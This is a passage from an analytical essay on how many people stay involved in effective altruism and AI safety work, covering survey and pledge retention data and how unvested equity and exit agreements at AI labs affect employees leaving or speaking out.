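The 885 people are not a subset of the 1,500, though. Some had joined by 2014 but missed that year's survey, which makes retention look better than it was. Others took the 2014 survey and were still involved in 2018 but didn't answer again, which makes it look worse. Wildeford's write-up mentioned both problems but gave the direction of the error only for the first. In the discussion of the forum version, *EA Survey 2018 Series*, a reader argued that the two errors should roughly cancel out, and that if anything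 the method would underestimate retention because people tire of surveys. Wildeford agreed that this was probably right.

If people remember correctly when they joined, the ratio of 59% equals the true retention rate times the 2018 response rate, divided by the 2014 response rate. If the two response rates were equal, retention was 59%. If those who stayed were only three quarters as likely to answer in 2018 as members had been in 2014, true retention was 79%. If they were a quarter more likely to answer, perhaps because the organisers had publicised the survey better, it was 47%. Nobody knows either response rate, because nobody has a list of everyone in EA.

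Another reader suggested that people don't give up on EA's ideas and "just stop spending time on the EA census". That is surely true of some people, which is a reason to treat the 40% as a loss of contact with the community. Wildeford had himself drifted out of the atheist movement, partly because he no longer thought it important to reduce the influence of religion. A reader who had made the same move reported no change in values and had found EA a better way to act on them, but would have disappeared from an atheist survey just as Wildeford would.

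### Matching by computer and by hand

West (2021), in *Some 2021 CEA Retention Statistics*, used a program to check whether people who had used CEA's event applications, online forum or donation platform in 2020 had used any of them in 2021, and whether they had taken the latest EA Survey. This was possible because CEA had recently moved all three services to a single login. Depending on the group, between 56% and 70% were found again.

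One group was 129 people who attended an online conference in 2020 and said they worked for an EA organisation. The program found 90 of them. West looked up the other 39 on LinkedIn and on their employers' websites. Sixteen were still in the same job, five had moved to another job that he considered part of EA, and he personally knew that eight others were involved. Three had only ever been volunteers, one could not be traced, and six seemed to have left EA. Counting those six as the only losses gives a retention rate of 95.3% over about a year.

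Automatic matching gave a loss of 30% and a check by hand gave 5%, for the same people in the same year. Over five years, an annual loss of 30% would leave only 17% of people, while 5% would leave 77%. Some of the gap comes from the short period West could search. He published in early July 2021, so anyone who next used a CEA service that autumn would appear to have dropped out. The forum also recorded only logged-in readers.

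Checking by hand would close less of the gap for people in ordinary jobs. West could confirm most of his cases because EA organisations list their staff, but a public search would rarely reveal a nurse's donations.

West observed that his annual retention rate of 95.3% was almost identical to the 95.6% implied by Todd's estimate of 20% drop-out over five years. The agreement is weaker than it looks because six losses out of 129 are compatible with a true drop-out rate anywhere from 2% to 10% a year. Over five years that becomes 10% to 40%, which covers Todd's estimates for all four of his groups. West also counted departures, whereas Todd said he was focusing on reduced involvement.

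He then calculated that CEA would have to follow 185 people to notice retention falling from 95% to 90% a year. This assumes the old rate is known exactly. If CEA had to measure both rates, it would need about 435 people in each of the two cohorts it compared. A fellowship that admits 120 people at a time therefore can't expect to notice even a doubling of its yearly exit rate from one cohort to the next, and would do better to combine several cohorts.

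### The counts side by side

The table gives the share of each sample that dropped out, with a 95% interval calculated from the counts by Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples and counts of zero. The intervals account only for chance, not for mistakes about who had left or for lists that omit people who had already gone.

| Sample | Period | What counts as a loss | Lost | 95% interval | People in ordinary jobs? |
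|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savoie, 50% donors | 5 years | Fell below the 50% level | 7 of 16 (44%) | 23–67% | Some |
| Savoie, 50% donors | 5 years | Left altogether | About 2 of 16 (12.5%) | 3–36% | Some |
| Savoie, 10% donors | 5 years | Fell below the 10% level | 14 of 22 (64%) | 43–80% | Some |
| Todd, CEA's 2011 team | 9 years | Dropped out | 3 of 17 (18%) | 6–41% | At least one |
| Todd, 2014 retreat, everyone | 6 years | Doing less than keeping the 10% Pledge | About 10 of 69 (14%) | 8–25% | Yes |
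| Todd, 2014 retreat, speakers | 6 years | Same | 1 of 24 (4%) | 1–20% | Four at most |
| Todd, 2014 retreat, staff | 6 years | Same | 0 of 14 | 0–22% | Two at most |
| Todd, top career changes | About 2 years | Left EA | 0 of about 27 | 0–12% | Probably |
| Wildeford, EA Survey | 4 years | Missing from a later survey | About 615 of 1,500 (41%) | None, as the groups differ | Yes, many |
| West, staff of EA organisations | About 1 year | Left EA work and CEA's services | 6 of 129 (5%) | 2–10% | No |

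The lowest figures come from people who mostly worked in the movement. Someone with a job at an EA organisation sees other members every day and would have to resign to lose touch, so the finding that 0 of 14 staff left is very weak evidence about a programmer at a bank. The EA Survey includes far more people in ordinary jobs, but its measure of leaving is the vaguest. The most relevant sample is therefore the ordinary guests at the 2014 retreat, about 29% of whom had left after six years (interval 16% to 47%).

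Whether that is high depends on what is normal for a movement of mostly young people. For *Retention in EA*, West (2021) spent a day looking for comparisons and was not very happy with any of them. In a study of former members of Baptist youth groups, 42% of those who had been most involved no longer reported high involvement. West adjusted for their ages and converted this to 54% over five years, well above Todd's 20%. A reader objected that only 8% had fallen below moderate involvement, and that a move from high to moderate would not count as dropping out in Todd's samples. West replied that the researcher had recruited people through church mailing lists and Facebook groups, which would miss many who had left. Both points are sound, so it is unclear from this study which movement keeps its members better.

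West also compared EA's drop-out rate with that of vegetarians, which he first put at 14–26% over five years. After a reader questioned this, he found that he had entered yearly rates by accident and corrected the range to 53–77%. The old figures are still in his summary table, next to a conclusion that EA retains people about as well as vegetarianism or slightly worse. On the corrected figures, EA retains people better, even at the 40% drop-out rate Todd estimated for his least involved group.

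Data from the civil rights movement cover a longer period. In 1964, Freedom Summer sent volunteers, mostly students, to do dangerous unpaid work. Twenty years later, 48% of them were active in some social movement, compared with 33% of those who had applied and then withdrawn. Nearly all of these people must have spent the intervening years in other kinds of work, so these rates are a reasonably encouraging precedent, though being active in any social movement is a loose test of commitment.

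### After the FTX collapse

In 2020 Todd noted that EA had not yet been through a major scandal and that people might leave in large numbers when one came. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors, collapsed. The EA Survey team questioned 398 people between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024, and 39% said they were at least slightly less engaged with EA than a year earlier, 31% reported no change and 29% said they were more engaged.

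The question covered changes since December 2022, several weeks after FTX collapsed, so it missed people's first reactions. It also reached only people who still answered EA surveys. Both problems suggest that the true decline was larger. But some people in any group are always becoming less involved, and without answers to the same question from an uneventful year, it is hard to say how much of the 39% was due to the collapse.

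Only about 4% of people had stopped working on any EA project and 2.5% had stopped donating to EA causes, while 31% had stopped using the name "EA" but still promoted its projects or ideas. This suggests that much of what people call reduced engagement with AI safety is people distancing themselves from a label.

The same survey gives programmes a reason to be cautious about asking alumni to look back. The team matched some respondents to their answers from late 2022, when they rated their satisfaction with the community at 7.4 out of 10 on average. A year later, the same people recalled their satisfaction shortly after the collapse as 6.9 on average. They may have been thinking of a slightly later period, when more was known, but alumni's memories of how committed they were five years ago are probably no more accurate.

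The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum* reports that participation in the Centre's events and programmes fell moderately through 2023 and 2024, then recovered, growing 20–25% in 2025 at every level of engagement. These figures are totals, so they don't show how many people left and were replaced by newcomers.

### People who answered in both 2022 and 2024

The 2024 EA Survey had 2,078 respondents, about 40% fewer than the 2022 survey. Many people may have left EA, fewer may have heard about the survey, or more of those who heard about it may have ignored it.

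The team also asked respondents how likely they were to be involved in three years, if the community still existed in roughly its present form. About 86% thought it likely, 9% gave even odds and 5% thought it unlikely. People who rated themselves highly engaged were somewhat more confident. But the survey reached only people who were still in the community, and Savoie's acquaintances had been confident too. The forecast can't be checked until late 2027.

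Tracking the same people is now easier than it was in 2018. According to *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* (2024), people who took the 2022 survey and consented could have some of their old answers filled in automatically. More than 90% of respondents in each year logged in or gave an email address. When a reader suggested that left-wing members had been leaving, the survey team used these records to look for the 2022 respondents in the 2024 data and published the counts by political view.

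Together, the counts cover about 3,200 people from 2022, and about 730 of them (23%) appeared again in 2024. The other 77% cannot all have left. If 90% of the original group were still involved, about a quarter of those still involved took the survey again. If only 60% were, 38% did. Both rates are plausible. Of the 187 people who quit the 2022 survey before the question about politics, only five came back, which suggests that patience with surveys strongly affects who reappears.

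The match is better for comparing groups, provided their members are about equally likely to skip a survey. In 2024, 77% of left-wing respondents were missing, compared with 73% of the centre-left and 74% of the centre, so there was little sign that the left was leaving faster. Of the left-wing respondents who did return, 27% now described themselves as centre-left. Someone who saw only each year's totals could easily have mistaken this change of views for left-wing people leaving.

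The survey team could compare people in ordinary jobs with everyone else in the same way. About 10% of respondents in 2022, or roughly 300 people, said earning to give was their main career strategy. If the share of them who took the survey again in 2024 differed from the share of other respondents who did by more than about five percentage points, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. No such comparison has turned up in the published results so far. It would be the first to cover hundreds of people, but donors who stay committed may have less reason to fill in a community survey than people who work in the community. The team would need donation records to distinguish donors who lost their commitment from those who only stopped taking the survey, and the main survey has not asked about donations since 2020.

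## Giving pledges kept and abandoned in ordinary jobs

Giving What We Can, which runs the 10% Pledge, has the donation records that the EA Survey lacks. The pledge lasts for life and people can keep it in any paid job, so it is a useful comparison for someone who wants to contribute to AI safety from outside the field. The records cover people who pledged as early as 2009. Pledgers can enter their donations on a personal dashboard, and the organisation's website automatically records donations made through it.

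Most pledgers probably have ordinary jobs, though the evaluations don't list their occupations. *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025) counted about 5,300 people who had pledged before 2023 and recorded no donations that year. They were about 65% of all pledgers by then, so the total was roughly 8,200. Todd's estimates from 2020 covered about 2,000 of the most engaged people in EA. Even if all of them had pledged and worked for EA organisations, three quarters of pledgers would have been outside those organisations. Some of those were students or out of work, but the average pledger was about 30 on joining, so most had presumably left university.

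### Estimates from 2014 and 2018

The first estimate came from Giving What We Can, which reported in 2014 that 1.7% of members left each year and another 4.7% went silent, meaning they had not answered its roughly yearly check-ins for two years. Wildeford and Neil Dullaghan quote these figures in a later part of the *EA Survey 2018 Series*, where they give the combined rate as 5.8% in one place and about 4.8% in another. At those rates, between 74% and 78% of members would remain after five years. But someone who joined in 2013 could not have been silent for two years by 2014, so the method would understate the rate for a growing organisation unless the analysis allowed for this.

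Wildeford and Dullaghan compared the estimate with what pledgers told the EA Survey about their income and donations. Among pledgers who were not students and earned more than $10,000, 62% reported giving at least 10% of their income in 2015, 54% in 2016 and 52% in 2017.

Some of the others may also have been keeping the pledge, because people sometimes combine two years' donations for tax reasons, and in many countries the tax year doesn't match the calendar year. When Wildeford and Dullaghan averaged 2015 and 2016, the share rose to 69%. A reader who considered these problems guessed that 73% of the pledgers in the sample were complying, with a 90% interval of 45% to 88%. That guess doesn't cover pledgers who didn't take the survey.

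Jeff Kaufman, another reader, expected the true share to be much lower, because people who pledge and then drift away mostly don't take EA surveys. He suggested picking 25 members at random and pursuing them with handwritten letters, phone calls or a message from a friend. If 15 of the 25 turned out to be giving, the 95% interval would run from 41% to 77%. That range is wide, but the method would avoid most of the bias in a survey of hundreds of volunteers. A fellowship could do the same with its alumni.

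Pledgers who missed the 10% target hadn't necessarily stopped giving. On average they gave 4.5% of their income, compared with 2.4% among people who also gave less than 10% but had never pledged. An engineer who gave 4.5% of her income to AI safety would easily count as committed under the 1% rule suggested earlier.

The survey is also the only source found so far that compares pledgers by type of job. Those in academia and for-profit companies were much more likely to keep the pledge than those who worked for the government or had no job. But income was the strongest predictor, and it probably explains part of this difference.

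### Donation records by cohort

Giving What We Can's evaluation for 2020–22 gives a better idea of when people leave, because it grouped pledgers by the year they joined and reported the share of each group who recorded any donation in each later year.

Kaufman, whose wife is a former president of Giving What We Can, plotted the figures in *GWWC Reporting Attrition Visualization*. Recording of donations fell sharply at first and then by about 2–6% a year, though he noted that this range depends heavily on where one thinks the early fall ends. It fell faster among people who joined from about 2015 onwards. This may be because early members had to post a paper form, which would have put off anyone who wasn't serious. Another possible reason is that more recent pledgers make their first donation through the website, which records it automatically. If they later give elsewhere and don't log it,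 they seem to have stopped giving.

Whitfield combined the 2013–2023 cohorts and fitted a curve for the share of pledgers recording a donation t years after pledging: P(t) = c + (y₀ − c)(1 − r)^t. In this formula, y₀ is the share in the first year (59.4%), c is the floor that the share approaches (27.8%), and r is the fraction of the remaining gap between the share and the floor that closes each year (48%).

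| Years since pledging | Share recording a donation | Fall since the previous year, relative to those then recording |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | – |
| 1 | 44% | 26% |
| 2 | 36% | 18% |
| 3 | 32% | 11% |
| 4 | 30% | 7% |
| 5 | 29% | 4% |

Because 41% of pledgers recorded nothing even in the first year, it would be wrong to conclude that 70% leave within five years. Some of those 41% may never have started giving, and others gave without recording it. Recording roughly halved between the first year and year five. That is a fall of about 13% a year, somewhat faster than Todd's estimate of 10% a year for pledge takers with little other involvement in EA. The figures are net of people who resume recording after a gap.

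Most of the fall comes in the first two years after the pledge. Nobody knows whether the first two years in an ordinary job are equally risky.

The curve is less reliable over a whole career. Whitfield assumed that the share would stay near 28% until pledgers retired, but had only ten years of data and acknowledged that the share might fall again. Kaufman saw no sign that the decline stops. If the share recording donations kept falling by 4% a year after year five, only about 16% of pledgers would still be recording them after 20 years.

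The next evaluation, which covers 2025, found that pledgers leave faster than previously estimated, so the percentages in the table are probably too high. It is unclear by how much, because *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation (executive summary)* (Whitfield, 2026) doesn't give the new rate or the size of the change.

### People who give without recording it

The main objection to all these figures is that the pledge requires people to give but not to record their donations. Several of Kaufman's readers said they were still giving but rarely or never logged it, including one who had kept the pledge for ten years. But these people still read posts about the pledge, so they can't tell us much about pledgers who have lost touch.

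Giving What We Can asked a sample of pledgers how much they had really given in 2023. Only about 10% of those with no recorded donations replied, compared with 37% of everyone else. Of the 48 people without recorded donations who replied, 20 confirmed that they had given nothing to highly effective charities. On average, the 48 had given $4,500 more than the records showed. If the same were true of all 5,300 pledgers without recorded donations, the records would be missing almost $25 million for that year, which Whitfield found implausible.

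The organisation then emailed 50 of the non-recorders who had not replied and contacted 25 people on LinkedIn. Six gave a figure, and all six had donated nothing to highly effective charities. Two more said they had donated but gave no amount, and Whitfield left them out of the calculation. One of the two believed the money had gone to highly effective charities, so leaving that person out is debatable.

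If the six were typical of everyone who hadn't replied, only about 5% of non-recorders gave in 2023. Together with the people who did record donations, that means about 40% of pledgers who hadn't formally withdrawn gave something that year. (A later sentence in the evaluation mistakenly gives 40% as the share who did *not* give.)

The result depends heavily on those few replies. If we count the two people who gave vague answers as donors, a quarter of those who hadn't replied to the first survey would be giving, and the overall share would rise to about 53%. If the people who hadn't replied gave as often as the 48 who had, the overall share would be 73%. The lower part of this range is more likely because people who have kept a promise have more reason to answer a question about it, but eight people are too few to be sure.

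Most people who answered the follow-up said they either intended to donate in future or had no income. Neither answer suggests that they no longer care, although those who had given up on the pledge were probably less likely to reply. Some who intend to give later may also never start. One for the World (OFTW) asks people to pledge 1% of their income, and according to its *Pledge Retention*, pledges that start more than two years in the future are far less likely to take effect. OFTW also loses 22% of pledged dollars each year to failed payments and cancellations, though some of these donors, like Daniel, may never have decided to stop.

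Records can also overstate giving. Until recently, if a pledger logged a regular monthly donation, the system kept counting it until they cancelled the entry, even if they had stopped giving. A preliminary check suggested that correcting the old records could reduce estimated lifetime donations by 20% or more. The correction would also lower the 28% floor.

### When giving holds steady but people leave

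The 2020–22 evaluation found that average giving per pledger stayed level or rose slightly over the years, even though many people left. This can happen when those who remain give more. Suppose 100 pledgers each give $5,000 in their first year, for a total of $500,000. If only 40 still give some years later, but they average $12,500 each, the total is again $500,000, and looking only at the total would hide the fact that 60 people had stopped giving.

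The 40 who stayed may have been the larger donors all along, so they need not have increased their own donations by 150%. If they had given $9,500 each at the start and the other 60 had given $2,000 each, the average would still have been $5,000, but the 40 would have had to raise their donations by only about a third. This probably explains some of the increase, since pledgers with higher incomes are more likely to keep the pledge.

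It is less clear whether higher giving fully makes up for the people who leave. CEARCH, an outside evaluator of Giving What We Can, found that each cohort gave about the same amount year after year. It estimated an increase of $35 a year per pledger, which could easily be due to chance. Whitfield's 2025 report instead found that average giving fell as people left, because those in recent cohorts who kept recording donations gave a fairly constant $8,500 or so a year. According to the 2026 summary, people leave faster than that report assumed, but those who stay give more over time. The estimated lifetime giving of an average new pledger is still about $100,000, so the two changes must roughly cancel out.

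A funder who mainly wants money for AI safety might be satisfied if total donations stay steady. The number of people who keep giving matters more to someone about to take an ordinary job, because in the example they would have a 60% chance of stopping, however much the others gave.

### Trying the pledge first

Some people begin with a Trial Pledge, a promise to give a percentage of their income for a limited period. About 10% of the trials that began between 2014 and 2023 led to a 10% Pledge that was still active when Whitfield did the analysis for the 2025 report. According to the 2026 summary, people who move from a trial to the 10% Pledge are much more likely to keep it than the average pledger. Largely because of this, Giving What We Can more than doubled its estimate of what a Trial Pledge is worth, to $5,000.

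This doesn't prove that trials make people more likely to stay. Suppose that 100 people take the 10% Pledge straight away and 30 are still giving five years later. If all 100 had done a trial first, and only those 30 had gone on to pledge, retention among pledgers would have been 100% rather than 30%. But the same 30 people would be giving in both cases, because the trial would only have kept the other 70 from being counted as pledgers.

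A trial may also have its own effect. Whitfield suggested in 2025 that trial pledgers get used to giving regularly and know what they are agreeing to when they take the full pledge. Giving What We Can could test this by recommending a trial to a random half of the people considering a pledge and the 10% Pledge to the rest. It would need to follow everyone in both halves, including those who finish a trial and don't take the full pledge.

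Even if trial pledges only select people who are already committed, they can be useful to someone who is unsure how long their commitment will last. A person who finds it hard to give 5% for six months learns this before promising 10% for life.

### Giving compared with work on AI safety

Donating is easier to keep up than research. A monthly payment, once set up, continues through a busy year at work, while a research project needs free evenings and up-to-date knowledge. This suggests that people who plan to do research in their spare time will stop sooner than pledgers. But taking the pledge requires much less effort than getting into a selective fellowship and spending months on it, so fellows may be more committed to begin with. No one has measured the size of either effect.

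The donation records also cover many causes besides AI. Giving What We Can recommends charities working on global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks, and AI is only one part of the last group. Probably few people took the pledge because of AI. Anyone who switched from AI safety to another cause and kept recording donations would still be counted as a continuing donor.

Conversely, someone who leaves a bank for a badly paid job in AI safety might stop donating and appear to have dropped out while still committed. In the 2018 survey data, pledgers who worked in research or for charities were less likely to be keeping the pledge than those who were earning to give. Some of the researchers and charity workers may have decided that accepting a lower salary was enough of a contribution.

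## How pay and unvested equity affect leaving and speaking out

An engineer who leaves a bank for a badly paid safety job gives up future salary. One who leaves an AI lab may also lose shares that the company has promised her, and these can be worth far more than her salary. Studies of other companies suggest that such shares make people stay longer, though they may only delay departures. Once an employee owns the shares, they can make leaving easier because she can afford to earn less. Nobody has measured either effect among people at AI labs who want to reduce the risks of AI.

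### How lab equity works

A company usually grants equity when someone joins. The grant may be options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed on the day of the grant (the exercise price), or restricted stock units (RSUs), which turn into shares once the employee has met certain conditions. The grant vests over several years, usually four in technology companies, and an employee who leaves normally loses whatever hasn't vested. Some grants also have a cliff, a minimum time before anything vests. With a four-year schedule and a six-month cliff, someone who leaves after five months gets nothing, and someone who leaves after six months keeps an eighth of the grant.

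Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, joined in April 2024 and received 14 million options with an exercise price of $1.30. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which draws on the company's prospectus, he had exercised about 77,000 of them in 2025, could exercise another 5.75 million at the end of that year, and had about 8.17 million still unvested. Just under 42% of the grant had therefore vested after 20 months, as it would with equal monthly instalments over four years.

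Vested shares can be hard to turn into cash. While a company is private, staff can usually sell only when it arranges a sale, often a tender offer, in which a buyer offers a set price for a limited number of shares. Many private companies also cancel vested options that an employee doesn't exercise within about three months of leaving, so she may have to pay the exercise price and any tax before she can sell any shares. If the company lists on a stock exchange, a lock-up stops existing shareholders from selling for some months.

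### The cost of leaving

Suppose an engineer receives a $1 million grant of RSUs that vests evenly over four years. By the end of her first year, the company's value has risen fivefold, so the whole grant is worth $5 million. She owns a quarter of it, or $1.25 million, and would lose the other $3.75 million by resigning. The table shows how these amounts change if the share price then stays the same.

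| Years served | Vested | Lost by resigning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.25 million | $3.75 million |
| 2 | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| 3 | $3.75 million | $1.25 million |
| 4 | $5 million | Nothing |

If the grant had been options with an exercise price equal to the share price when she joined, she would have had to pay $750,000 for the unvested shares. Her loss after one year would then be $3 million.

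The $3.75 million is also pay for three more years of work, so giving it up isn't quite like losing savings. If she is deciding whether to leave now or next month, the relevant figure is the about $104,000 that vests each month. That is still a strong reason to wait, and she will have the same reason the following month.

A rival lab can offer an employee new equity to replace the unvested equity she loses by leaving, but a university or a safety charity almost never can. Unvested equity therefore discourages people from leaving for safety work much more than from leaving for a competitor.

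The cost of leaving can rise even as shares vest. If the share price doubled again in the engineer's second year, the unvested half of her grant would be worth $5 million, and she would lose more by resigning then than a year earlier. Something similar has happened to Rao. Anthropic's prospectus valued his unvested options at about $134 million at the end of 2025. If they kept vesting at the same pace, he had about 5 million unvested options left when the company listed in November 2026, but at the listing price they would have been worth more than $400 million after subtracting the exercise price.

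Companies can also make further grants to current employees, and an employee who gets a new grant every year never reaches the last row of the table. Rao, for example, received 1.1 million more options and 1.9 million RSUs in February 2026.

By the end of her fourth year, though, the engineer in the example owns $5 million in shares. Even if she paid 40% in tax, the remaining $3 million would cover 30 years of spending at $100,000 a year. She could work for a small safety organisation, do unpaid research or criticise her former employer without worrying about her next salary. But four years is long enough for her interest in doing these things to fade or her spending to grow.

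### Current terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported. The company had priced them at $83.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left in September 2026, said in an interview that new staff must stay six months before any of their equity vests. This is one person's account, but he had good reason to know.

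Anthropic's lock-up lasts up to 180 days for most existing holders and up to 365 days for the co-founders and anyone who owns more than 0.5% of the company. Staff other than the founders could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day. They can sell another 35% after Anthropic publishes its 2026 results, according to VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, a Reuters report. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists further releases through 2027.

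Most employees will then have to sell through plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many must wait 60 days between making a plan and selling. Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* gives the American regulator's minimum as 30 days. An employee who wants to sell her shares before resigning in protest therefore has to plan the sale months ahead.

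The lock-up also covers former employees, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, so people can't escape it by resigning. But some were able to sell earlier, in a tender offer that Anthropic completed in April 2026. Selected shareholders, including current and former employees, sold about 180 million shares at $25.91 each.

Much of the equity held by Anthropic's staff hasn't vested. On 30 September 2026, employees had paper gains of $119 billion on their options, of which about $73 billion had vested. Another 1.03 billion shares were in RSUs whose service condition would still be unmet on the day of the listing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old*. At $83 a share, the RSUs were worth about $85 billion and the unvested options about $55 billion. If all staff resigned, they would lose this roughly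 $140 billion, or about 60% of the value of all outstanding options and RSUs.

Most of these people joined recently. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 in September 2026, so at least 82% of the later group had been there for 21 months or less. On a four-year schedule like Rao's, those recent recruits would have vested at most 44% of their first grant. A fellow who took a product job at Anthropic in 2025 is probably near the top of the table above, where leaving costs the most.

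Many people could still afford to leave. Sacra, which researches private companies, used a model to estimate that around 2,800 current and former employees each held at least $1 million in vested equity before tax. Reuters could not verify the estimate, and the prospectus doesn't report individual holdings. If the estimate is about right, these people could live for several years on their vested equity once they can sell it.

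OpenAI is still private. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company's chance to list had moved to 2027 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). Ryan, in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*, described its president as confident about the business but still waiting for the right time to list. Until it does, OpenAI's staff depend on the share sales it arranges.

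The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI was abolishing its six-month vesting cliff. If that is still the policy, someone who has doubts in their third month loses less by leaving OpenAI than by leaving Anthropic. Less is public about OpenAI's other terms, and either company's terms may not apply to every employee.

### Studies of equity and departures

It is hard to tell from ordinary company data how much unvested equity keeps people in their jobs, because companies tend to give the most equity to the people they most want to keep. Those people may be more or less likely to leave than their colleagues even without the equity.

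In *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity*, Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2018) used a change in American accounting rules to test whether unvested equity keeps chief executives from leaving. The new rule, FAS 123-R, was about to make companies record unvested options as an expense. More than 700 companies avoided the expense by letting the options vest early, so executives could leave without losing them. Each company's compliance date depended on its financial year, which presumably had little to do with whether its chief executive was thinking of leaving, so the researchers could compare departures at companies that the rule affected at different times. They found that the share of chief executives who left voluntarily rose from about 6% to about 19%.

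The effect is large, and the study's design makes it fairly convincing that the equity caused it. But the effect would probably be a different size for an engineer at a lab. Chief executives are older and usually already rich, and many leave to retire. The companies also removed the reason to stay all at once, whereas most lab employees lose it month by month. An engineer with most of her wealth in unvested shares might respond more strongly than a chief executive, or less so if other labs want to hire her.

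*The Option to Quit* (Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep, 2018) studied ordinary employees at companies that gave large option grants to much of their workforce. Fewer employees left at first after a grant, but in the third year departures rose by about as much as they had fallen in total until then. The grants seem to have delayed departures rather than prevented them.

If the same is true at AI labs, a training programme that checks on alumni after two years will find many who are still at a lab because they are waiting for their shares to vest. Their staying would not mean that they had settled there or lost interest in safety work. But the companies in the study gave most employees far less than Anthropic's staff now hold. People may well put up with a job for two years to earn an extra $50,000 but behave quite differently for $5 million.

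There is also some evidence that vested wealth helps people leave. Babina, Ouimet and Zarutskie (2017), in *Going Entrepreneurial?*, found that when companies went public, their employees became more likely to leave for start-ups, but no more likely to leave for established companies. They suggested that employees whose shares had made them richer could better afford the risk of joining a new company.

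Small AI safety organisations, like start-ups, pay badly and may close, so Anthropic's listing could lead some staff to join or found one. The listing could just as easily lead them to found companies that build more powerful models. The study counted moves to start-ups in general, so it doesn't predict how many people will move into safety work.

None of these studies recorded why people left or whether they criticised their employer afterwards. They suggest that money affects when people leave, but they can't be used to estimate how many of a programme's alumni stay silent because of it. Besides making it expensive to leave, a financial stake may change what people believe about their employer.

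### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees normally keep their vested equity whatever they say after leaving. Until May 2024, OpenAI employees couldn't be certain of this. Kelsey Piper reported in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024) that the company asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity.

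In the earlier example, an engineer who resigned after three years would lose $1.25 million in unvested shares as usual, and would then have to choose between keeping another $3.75 million and staying free to criticise the company. The longer someone had worked there, the more they stood to lose by refusing to give up that freedom, which is the reverse of how vesting normally works.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI and left in April 2024, refused to sign the agreement. He believed he was giving up equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. His case suggests that some people will sacrifice a great deal to be able to speak, but it doesn't show how many others signed reluctantly. Because the agreement was secret, outsiders couldn't tell who had accepted it.

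After Piper's article appeared, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause should not have been in its documents. He said he hadn't known about it. Piper then published more documents in *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees*, including company papers with such provisions and Altman's signature. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It released most of them from the ban on criticism, except where the promise was mutual, and said it would remove the ban from its standard exit papers.

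OpenAI could still put pressure on former employees through its tender offers. Its documents gave it wide control over who could take part, and vested shares in a private company are of little use to someone who can't sell them. In June 2024, CNBC reported that the company would treat current and former staff alike in future sales, but former employees still have to trust that the policy will continue. Former Anthropic employees will have less to worry about once the lock-up ends, because they can then sell on the stock market without the company's invitation.

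Anthropic said in July 2024 that some of its past severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement terms, and that it would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. There was no suggestion that it had threatened to take back vested equity.

These changes make the silence of former OpenAI staff slightly more informative. Before May 2024, someone who left and said nothing might have been content, indifferent or afraid of losing vested equity worth several million dollars. That fear is now a less likely explanation, though confidentiality agreements still apply, and people may not want to upset former colleagues or future employers.

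### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon worked at Anthropic in pretraining, a non-safety job. In September 2026, after four months there, he announced on X that he was resigning because he thought Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that Coxon's first shares would have vested two months later.

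How much he gave up is not public. Suppose he had received $1 million in RSUs at the price of the April tender offer, vesting over four years. At the listing price, the grant would have been worth $3.2 million, and he would have secured an eighth of it, about $400,000, by waiting two more months. The real figure could be several times higher or lower. But the $400,000 gives a better idea of the cost of his timing than the full $3.2 million, which would have taken four years of work there to earn.

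Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. That makes his warning somewhat more credible, since a common objection to such warnings is that they advertise how powerful a company's models are. But he still held shares in OpenAI from his earlier job there. He criticised both companies, so it seems unlikely that he planned to profit from his statement, but he still had a financial interest in the industry. His OpenAI shares may also have made it easier to give up his Anthropic shares. A first-time employee with student debt would have found the same choice harder.

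His short stay may also have helped because after four months he had little vested wealth to protect and hadn't had time to build his life around the job. As Mills pointed out, other researchers who resigned over safety had worked at their companies for years and had presumably vested shares. So people have resigned publicly both with almost no equity at stake and with a lot of it already secured. This would fit the idea that the years in between are the hardest time to leave, but a handful of cases can't establish it.

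Some people spoke out without leaving. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon's post, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune. Unvested equity evidently doesn't stop everyone from speaking out, at least at a company whose leaders have warned about the risks of AI.

### Moves between labs

The best-paid researchers changed employers often in 2026, which suggests that equity did not tie them firmly to their companies. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reported that Noam Shazeer had left Google for OpenAI and that John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, had left Google for Anthropic. Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave the start-up Thinking Machines Lab within a year, reportedly to return to OpenAI. Several researchers whom Meta had hired at great expense also left soon after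 joining, some for OpenAI.

These moves don't show that unvested equity has no effect, because the new employer could often match what the old one had promised, and some researchers wanted shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before either company listed. Axios also mentioned reasons other than pay, such as access to computing power and influence over what a company builds. Health was a factor for Weng.

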